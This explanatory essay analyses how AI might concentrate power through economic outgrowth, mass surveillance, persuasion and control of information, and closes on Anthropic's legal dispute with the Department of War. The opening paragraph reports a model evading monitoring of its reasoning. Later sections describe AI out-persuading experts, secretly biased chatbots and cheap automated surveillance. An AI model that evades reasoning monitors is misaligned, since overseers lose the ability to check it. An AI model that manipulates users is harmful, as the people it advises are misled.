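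Restrictions can also fail. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview to about 40 partners in April 2026, and AI Central reports that a small private group used a contractor's credentials to gain access on the day of the announcement. One commenter in an online discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to become rarer once AI replaces human researchers, because no person would know the secrets. This would not protect a product that thousands of customers can query, and it might protect the research only if the company can control its AI. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra says that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

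### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country with a long lead in AI could dominate without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the rest. The idea depends on what Forethought elsewhere calls an industrial explosion, in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots, so production grows faster and faster. Forethought describes the analysis as speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

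An economy with 26% of world output, about the American share, would reach 90% after about 14 years if it grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would reach 99% after about 24 years. The formula for the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's after *t* years is:

(26 ÷ 74) × (1.30 ÷ 1.03)^t

The sum is simple, but what has to stay true for 24 years is extraordinary. The leader's economy would have to become about 540 times larger, with enough energy, materials and land to support it. Nobody could copy the technology well enough to grow faster than 3%, even with everything to gain from doing so. If other countries did eventually catch up and grow at 30% too, the leader's share would stop rising. Its final share would depend on how long it had been growing alone:

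| Years before the others also grow at 30% | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 29% |
| 5 years | 53% |
| 10 years | 78% |
| 14 years | 90% |
| 24 years | 99% |

A seven-month lead, like the one over open-weight models in cybersecurity, would barely change the distribution of output at these growth rates. Forethought's own argument requires less time because it assumes that larger economies grow faster, as they can put more output into building AI workers. Suppose one bloc has 60% of output and grows by 6% a year, the other has 40% and grows by 4%, and each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The larger bloc would have 86% of output after 15 years and 93% after 16. Within another year, the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it could describe growth only for a limited period.

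A leader with 26% of world output would be at a disadvantage, though, because if the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy with the remaining 74% and outgrow it. Forethought accepts this and concludes that a country or trading bloc would need over half of world output first. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought also suggests that the United States could pass half alone, because it says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold with the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about one to three, rose eightfold, the United States would have 73% of world output. But on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share only tripled between 1700 and 1870, to about 9%, and other countries then copied its machines.

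No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought thinks a leader might accept this cost, or separate its economy gradually, if growth were fast enough to make up the loss within months. It considers copying the more serious objection. A rival can take a robot apart, train its own model on a commercial model's answers, or learn from a published result which approaches to try. In Forethought's example, American AI teaches German workers to build robots in existing German factories, because the machines are already there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the factories' owners might keep most of the profit, and the next generation of robots would be in Germany too.

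A government could forbid such sales to keep other countries behind, but this would make its own companies and voters poorer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it, but is unsure whether any country would do so. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states. It also suggests that a small group might make the effort after seizing the government, but then the lead would not have concentrated power on its own.

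Members of an alliance might also hesitate to start outgrowing the others because they could later be left behind in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a binding agreement could hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could forbid a breakaway.

If one country's economy outgrew the rest of the world's, that alone would not put a few people in charge. If the United States produced 99% of world output and remained a democracy, its 340 million people could still vote out their leaders. Most of humanity would have lost economic influence, but power would belong to a small group only if the country's elections, courts and need for workers had also weakened. The rest of the world would also be twice as rich as it is today after 24 years of 3% growth,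 and several of its states would still have nuclear weapons.

Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of these resources, particularly if others saw what was at stake.

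A single company would have an even harder task. Forethought supposes that a company gained a monopoly on the best AI and bought $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months and overtake everyone else's. But Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year in the period soon after human-level AI, so the same growth would take almost nine years. It has since said that faster doubling looks more plausible if AI first improves greatly through software alone. The company would still have to keep its monopoly and persuade a government with courts and an army not to intervene.

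### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States after World War II had the closest thing so far to a decisive technological lead. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test in August 1949. It also produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods. Yet it did not use this position to take control of other great powers. During those four years, Communists backed by Moscow took over Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

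One reason is that the American nuclear lead was smaller in practice than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the American stockpile held only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and few politicians wanted to start another war, although some public figures argued for threatening the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

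American efforts to keep the lead also failed sooner than expected. Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets in 1946, even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, tried to secure the world's best uranium ore and thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviets mined poorer ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed them details of the American design. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Limits on chips and model access might likewise fail to preserve a lead in AI.

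The comparison may still understate what a lead in AI could do. Atomic bombs did not design better bombs or make the American economy grow faster, so they did not help the United States extend its monopoly. Each bomb took scarce material and months of work, whereas a company can copy an AI model as many times as its chips allow. Bombs were also useful mainly for threatening destruction, so most threats to use them were hard to believe. AI could help a leader break into a rival's computers, find the rival's submarines or improve its own missile defences, all without destroying a city. The leader could take these steps one at a time, keeping each below the level at which a rival would risk war.

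Other differences make a lead in AI harder to hold than the American lead in nuclear weapons. The American government owned the bombs and sold none, while AI companies make money by selling access to their models to millions of customers. Several AI laboratories are also within months of each other in capability, whereas the United States had no close competitor in 1945.

The United States had elections and a free press during its nuclear monopoly, and President Truman was reluctant to use atomic weapons again after Nagasaki. We can't infer from his restraint what a ruler without those checks would have done with 50 bombs and no nuclear rival.

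## Surveillance, persuasion and control of information

Elections and a free press restrain leaders only if people can find out what those leaders are doing and talk to each other about it. A ruler who controlled information could therefore weaken both without abolishing either. He could use surveillance to learn what people are planning, or persuasion, censorship and secrecy to control what they hear. 80,000 Hours doubts that controlling information would be enough on its own to concentrate power, and most of the evidence supports that doubt, though it is less certain for AI advisers that people consult every day than for cameras or propaganda.

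### How many people it took to watch East Germany

Watching a population used to take many people. By 1988, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, which means the Stasi had one staff member or informer for every 57 people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about six million people to watch its 340 million residents.

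*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes the Stasi's informers as ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Somebody then had to read and file their reports. BStU's *About the archives* lists 111 kilometres of records, including about 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 card indexes. An officer who wanted everything on one person might have had to search several indexes by hand.

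*The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann, 2014) quotes former Stasi officer Wolfgang Schmidt on modern surveillance: "for us, this would have been a dream come true". Schmidt recalled that his department could tap only 40 telephones at a time. Spiekermann also reports the reply of Roland Jahn, who headed the Stasi Records Agency (BStU), that the Stasi existed to secure the power of one party. The Stasi helped that party keep its control of the army, the courts and most of the economy, but had not won that control for it.

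Even with so many informers, the party lost power. Dissent grew during the 1980s, and on 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while armed police and soldiers held back. Citizens began occupying Stasi offices in December and stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. The Stasi knew a lot about its opponents, but this was of little use once the government was unwilling to shoot them and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. A ruler with automated police might avoid that problem, but he would then rely on automated force as well as surveillance.

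Surveillance may also protect a ruler from opponents it never identifies, because people who distrust each other are harder to organise. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of the borders between Stasi districts, some of which recruited many more informers than others. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics. The effect on trust was modest. Raising the density of informers by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) lowered trust by a tenth of a standard deviation.

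### What automated reading would change

AI could do most of the reading that mass surveillance requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 16 million people writes or says 5,000 words a day on phones and computers. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so it would take about 670,000 people to read everything. If a language model cost 15 cents per million words, it could read the same 80 billion words for $12,000 a day, or $4.4 million a year. This is why a small security service might be able to watch everyone.

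Longview Philanthropy says governments and businesses already collect data faster than they can analyse it. It thinks near-ubiquitous surveillance may already be possible in advanced economies, especially if governments remove end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. This is a funder's judgement rather than a measurement, but it explains why mass domestic surveillance was one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow the US Department of War.

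AI surveillance would still produce many false alarms. Suppose one person in 10,000 is plotting against the government, and the AI correctly flags 99% of plotters but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 16 million people, it would flag about 1,600 plotters and 160,000 innocent people. The government would need to investigate much further to arrest only real plotters. If it merely wanted to frighten people, it could punish everyone the AI flagged, though it would risk turning loyal citizens into opponents.

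### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that automated surveillance reduces unrest predates today's language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 news reports of local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. The records included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

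The police bought more AI in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. It was harder to find out whether the AI reduced unrest, because police bought most of it where they had reason to expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. Some weather makes unrest more likely, particularly when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. If the AI worked, such weather should lead to a smaller increase in unrest in places where the police had already bought more of it.

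A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by about half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools. Police forces that acquired AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. China was therefore beginning to rely less on staff than the Stasi had.

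The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The Communist Party had governed for more than 60 years before the first of these purchases, so the study shows how AI can help a regime stay in power but does not examine how one might gain it.

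The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on surveillance can therefore improve the technology available to both that government and the firms' foreign customers.

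Governments can use facial recognition to identify people at a protest and language models to analyze what those people wrote beforehand. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media. As of late 2026, no study seems to have measured whether such tools reduce unrest as carefully as earlier research did for the systems that Chinese police bought before 2020. Language models are far more capable than those systems, so the earlier results probably understate what surveillance can now do.

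### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion could be more useful to a would-be ruler than surveillance, because it could win over people who would otherwise oppose him. If AI could reliably persuade voters, generals and judges to hand over power, persuasion alone would be enough to concentrate it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was AI or human. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders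 moved participants compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of an online panel | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

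The expert human debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

AI was more persuasive than the debaters largely because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner gave them false information.

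In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers increased them by 7 pence. The sums were small, but donations are better evidence of persuasion than stated opinions.

### From one conversation to a whole electorate

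These results don't show that AI could control a country's politics. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to chat for 14 minutes. If one voter in ten agreed, an average effect of 13 points among them would move the whole electorate by 1.3 points, which might decide a close referendum but would not silence an opposition.

The effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects of both AI and the canvassers on donations were no longer measurable after four and a half months. A campaign could time its conversations for the week before a vote, but a ruler who depended on persuasion would have to keep persuading people.

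He would also have competitors, who can use the same AI models. The experiments tested one persuader at a time, but voters hear from several parties. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over friends or doctors whom people already know. The researchers are less hopeful that people will dismiss arguments they know come from AI, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far.

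Most of these obstacles are smaller when the audience is a few hundred officials. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI lobbying campaign tailored to each of the 535 members of the US Congress, offering them money and AI help with re-election. Reaching so few people would be easy, but members have staff, parties and rival lobbyists to warn them, and no experiment has tested AI persuasion on people in that position.

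Keeping people ignorant may also be easier than changing their minds. 80,000 Hours points out that companies and governments could develop AI in secret, or that events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Either would make it harder for people to object in time, even if nobody lied to them.

### What manipulative rulers already controlled

Some dictators relied on controlling information long before modern AI. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman describe them in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and *Spin Dictators* (2022). In their account, most people can't tell directly whether a leader is competent, but a better-informed minority can. The leader bribes or censors that minority and tells everyone else that he is competent. He avoids mass terror because it would undermine the impression that he governs well. By Guriev and Treisman's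 count, such rulers made up 13% of the dictators who took power in the 1970s and 53% of those who did in the 2000s.

Peru under Alberto Fujimori shows that this kind of rule also requires money. Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 and closed Congress two years later with the army's support. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of the main television channels, and kept records of the payments. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that a typical bribe to a channel owner was about a hundred times as large as one to a politician. Montesinos evidently thought television was the most dangerous check on the government, but he could afford the bribes only because he already had access to state money.

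In September 2000 a small cable channel that Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, had not bought broadcast a video of him bribing a member of Congress. President Alberto Fujimori was out of office within about ten weeks. Hungary's Viktor Orbán also lost power, although his supporters owned most of the country's media. In both countries, control of information helped a sitting leader but did not keep him in office.

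China's censors seem to worry more about whether people act together than about what they believe. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets. Beraja and colleagues expect states to go further with AI, predicting what individuals will do and rewarding or punishing them accordingly. That too would require a state with rewards to offer and a police force to carry out the punishments.

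### Biased AI advisers

AI companies might influence what people know before they control any police, public office or television stations. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A chatbot doesn't have to look for an audience as a campaign does, and its users keep coming back, so a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade could be renewed every day. Whether repeated conversations sustain persuasion in this way is still an open question.

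Biased answers influence people in short experiments. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to consult a chatbot before giving political opinions or dividing up a city's budget. They had secretly instructed some chatbots to lean left or right. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. The bias need not be deliberate. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered voters discuss that year's presidential candidates with ordinary AI models. The models favoured Joe Biden without being told to, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Both studies used older models, and neither followed people long enough to show a lasting change.

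One altered instruction can change what a chatbot tells millions of people. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were strange. They would find it much harder to notice if a chatbot answered sensibly but left out the best arguments against a merger its maker wanted.

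For now, anyone who distrusts one chatbot can ask another, since several companies offer models of similar quality. Comparing models would protect people less if one company pulled far ahead, or if all the models shared a bias. It already protects them less when a government department uses a single supplier, because outsiders can't see the advice or compare it with another model's. A company that advised most ministries might influence many decisions, but ministers could still cancel the contract if they discovered this influence and had an alternative.

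### AI for journalists, courts and citizens

AI that can read large numbers of documents with little human labor is also useful to a government's critics. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, contained 11.5 million files, and more than 370 journalists spent about a year investigating them. AI could now do much of the initial searching. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that has flagged thousands of suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. Longview Philanthropy hopes that AI could give every journalist, judge and legislative assistant the equivalent of an expert research team, but warns that companies may not find such tools profitable enough to build.

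AI logs could also give courts a new kind of evidence. Officials who agree on something illegal in person may leave no record, but an AI system can log every instruction it receives. Longview proposes that governments keep these logs as official records but limit who may search them, because the logs also contain a lot of private information.

AI may also help people agree on what to do. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write statements that a divided group could support, and participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that talking to AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that AI can also persuade people to believe such theories, so the benefit depends on who writes the instructions. Hackenburg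 and colleagues expect cheap persuasion to help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, if they can get access to good models.

Governments have an advantage over these critics because they can demand data from phone companies and banks, while a journalist usually has to wait for a leak. Governments may also be able to read what activists type into an AI service, so the police could identify people who use it to organise a protest. Encryption and models that run on a person's own computer would reduce this danger.

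Finding evidence of abuse is also not enough to stop it. AI might have uncovered the bribery in Peru sooner, but stopping it would still have required a broadcaster willing to show the evidence and a Congress able to remove the president.

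## How the mechanisms could combine

Each mechanism examined so far would leave something that could still limit a ruler. Foreign states would remain after a coup by automated forces. People who lost their jobs could still vote, and a country that outgrew the rest of the world might still hold elections. A government that controlled what people heard would still need someone to carry out its orders. Extreme power concentration therefore seems to require several of these mechanisms at once, unless one of them would cause the others.

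### Four views of what matters most

80,000 Hours worries most about three mechanisms acting together: power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's understanding. The experts it consulted disagree about which matters most, but it does not report how many there were or how they split, so their disagreement does little to help rank the three.

Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British research-funding agency, who has discussed the subject with Hadshar on Forethought's podcast, considers the erosion of checks the most important general factor. In Hadshar's account of this view, laws, rivals' wealth and force, and access to the truth partly limit what people with ordinary human abilities can do. AI could make some actors so fast and capable that these checks no longer restrain them. Losing one check also makes the others easier to remove. For example, a president can ignore a court more safely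 when nobody else has money or troops. This view is almost true by definition, because power that no one can contest is power without effective checks. It identifies what would have to fail but does less to explain why it would.

A researcher linked to EuroSafeAI considers the automation of labour the main mechanism, since it would free rulers and owners from needing other people's work. A runaway lead in AI research would amplify this effect, but automation would shift power even if many companies and countries had equally good AI. Competition might move the profits from AI developers to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, but they would still go to owners instead of workers. The weak point in this argument is that a shift of income from workers to owners would not by itself put a small group in power, because millions of people own shares and they disagree about politics.

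80,000 Hours, arguing against its own view, also gives reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI may never become good enough at the things that matter, such as persuasion or AI research. Governments may redistribute the gains, and people who have power now, including voters, will try hard to keep it. More companies might also reach the frontier if progress depended less on expensive training runs and more on the computing a model uses while answering. The frequent changes of leader on Epoch's index support the idea that competition will continue. The idea that people will resist in time has less support, because they would first have to understand what was happening.

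These views conflict less than they seem to. Automation may be the underlying cause, but power would concentrate only if the checks on it failed. Power grabs, great wealth and deception are ways to make them fail. Someone could accept all of this and still expect power to stay distributed, because automation's effect might be weak or the checks might hold. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much one failure makes the next more likely.

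### How each process could help the others

History supports the link from political control to wealth better than the reverse. The East India Company could pay for a large permanent army only after it gained the right to tax Bengal. Someone who seized a government today could take over the data centres on its territory, but might struggle to keep them up to date because they depend on foreign suppliers and on engineers who could leave.

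Wealth is harder to turn into political control, as Standard Oil found when it bought legislators but still lost in court. But so far, the rich have mostly had to hire people, who can object to their instructions. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI could do such work, a rich person or company could attempt enormous projects without having to convince workers that they were acceptable. Wealthy rivals, independent courts or a government with its own AI could still stop them.

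Rulers have also found it easier to use public office to gain control of information than to use control of information to gain office. Fujimori's intelligence chief bribed television owners with state money, and Fidesz's supporters took over most of Hungary's media while the party governed. Fidesz still lost the 2026 election. Secrecy may help a would-be ruler more than propaganda does, since people can't oppose preparations they don't know about. But one employee with documents, or one rival company with a reason to publish them, could expose him.

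Wealth buys influence over information, such as by owning newspapers, and an AI company can also shape its chatbot's advice. Rival chatbots and open-weight models weaken this influence. The claim that control of information brings wealth has the least evidence. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a fictional story about Apex AI, in which the president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing behind American AI. Economic models running on Apex's systems forecast collapse if he does, people's AI advisers defend the merger, and the proposal to block it fails. A real president could consult economists or a competitor's model, so the story depends on the two merging companies already supplying most of the advice.

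Mechanisms can reinforce each other without growing indefinitely. Suppose 10% more wealth gives a company 5% more political influence, and 5% more influence brings it another 2% in wealth. Each round adds a fifth as much wealth as the one before, so the company's total gain levels off at 12.5%. The gain would keep growing only if each round added at least as much as the last. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for AI, so we can't tell whether they would lead to extreme concentration just from knowing that they exist.

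Growing power also provokes opposition. Standard Oil's dominance attracted hostile journalists, a federal lawsuit and new competitors. Control of information may matter most at this point, because it could keep people from reacting while someone gathers wealth or weapons.

### When several conditions share a cause

Even if extreme concentration of power requires several conditions, they may have a common cause that makes them all more likely at once. The obvious candidate is AI that could do nearly all human work. It could replace soldiers and officials, end governments' need for workers, and speed up its developer's research. Three conditions with a 30% chance each would all hold only 2.7% of the time if they were independent, but more often if they shared a cause like this.

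Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this development has a 30% chance of occurring. If it occurs, each condition has an 80% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has an 8.57% chance. Each condition still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.0857 = 0.3. If nothing else connects the conditions, the probabilities are:

All three hold: 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.0857³ = 0.154, or 15.4%

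At least one holds: 0.3 × (1 − 0.2³) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9143³) = 0.463, or 46.3%

The common cause makes the full combination almost six times as likely. It also lowers the chance that at least one condition holds, which was 65.7% when the conditions were independent, because they now tend to occur together or not at all. At least one condition holding was 24 times as likely as all three holding, and is now three times as likely. The table shows how the result depends on the strength of the connection.

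| Chance of each condition if the development occurs | Chance if it does not | All three hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no connection) | 30% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 4.4% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 8.57% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

This is a good answer to anyone who multiplies separate estimates and concludes that there is little to worry about. But a common cause may not be enough to produce all three conditions. If each has an independent 80% chance of holding once the development occurs, all three will hold only 51% of the time.

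The same development could also make one condition more likely and another less likely. Cheap, capable AI that anyone could download might replace workers and soldiers everywhere while making it hard for anyone to keep a lead. Suppose this development raises the chance of two conditions to 80% each, as before, but lowers the chance of the third, a lasting lead, to 10%. If the overall chance of a lasting lead is still 30%, its chance without the development must be 38.6%. All three conditions then hold together only 2.1% of the time, less often than if they were independent. The argument from a common cause therefore depends on the cause acting in the same direction on every condition, which is doubtful for a lasting lead.

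Separate safeguards are still worth having when the conditions share a cause. If each condition had its own safeguard that halved its chance of occurring, the chance of all three occurring would fall eightfold, from 15.4% to 1.9%. This assumes the safeguards work independently. If one government department ran all of them, whoever captured the department could switch them off together.

### What 272 experts expected

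*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In this Delphi study, held in three rounds between September and November 2025, experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years.

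On average, experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). Their estimate fell to 11% if practical, cost-effective measures were taken. For competition between AI developers, it fell further, from about 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

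The 18% estimate covers more than extreme power concentration. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the study counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Losses of $100 billion are about 0.1% of annual world output and could occur without any government falling. The scale also included global democratic collapse and permanent authoritarian rule, but experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered.

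The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Experts disagreed especially sharply about the chance of catastrophe from power centralization, which has no historical base rate.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that chance would be 85%. If a single development caused either all of them or none, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated, so the true figure could be far below 85%.

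Safeguards could also fail together. The experts held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for preventing harm, but competition gives developers a reason to skimp on precautions and to press governments for weaker rules. Developers' precautions and government rules might then weaken at the same time instead of making up for each other's failures.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

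Anthropic's refusal to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons became a test of whether an AI company and a government would limit each other's power. The US Department of War, which already relied on Claude, wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. The military reportedly used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

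Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The government did much more than end a contract worth up to $200 million. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The administration also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Some senators called this combination of ban and threat "incoherent and extreme", according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

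In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of them, along with the order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic, and found that the department had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Because the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, the department can still remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

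According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority thought the law did not require hostile intentions, and the court did not find that Anthropic had any. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from one agency's researchers and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The judges accepted that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. A government can therefore treat an AI's ability to refuse as a reason not to buy it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse to help with a coup.

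On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that governments could otherwise punish "any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the department, as Foretek reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

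On 18 November the government asked the court not to rehear the case, saying that it raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared in the news by early December.

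The department reasonably argues that a private company should not decide how an elected government uses its army. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's research, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the restrictions were broader than the two Anthropic describes. But Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those terms are as strict as they sound, Anthropic's two bans alone can't explain why the department treated the two companies so differently.

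Neither side could make the other give in, because each had alternatives. By May the department had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's plans to complete the move. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, but its annualised revenue grew from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Its November stock-market listing raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

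A large capability lead would have changed this. If Anthropic's AI had been the only one good enough, the department would have had to either accept the company's terms or take control of the company, which officials had already threatened to compel. A company with such a lead might gain a veto over the armed forces, or the government might absorb the company. Either way, one of them would no longer act as an independent check on the other.

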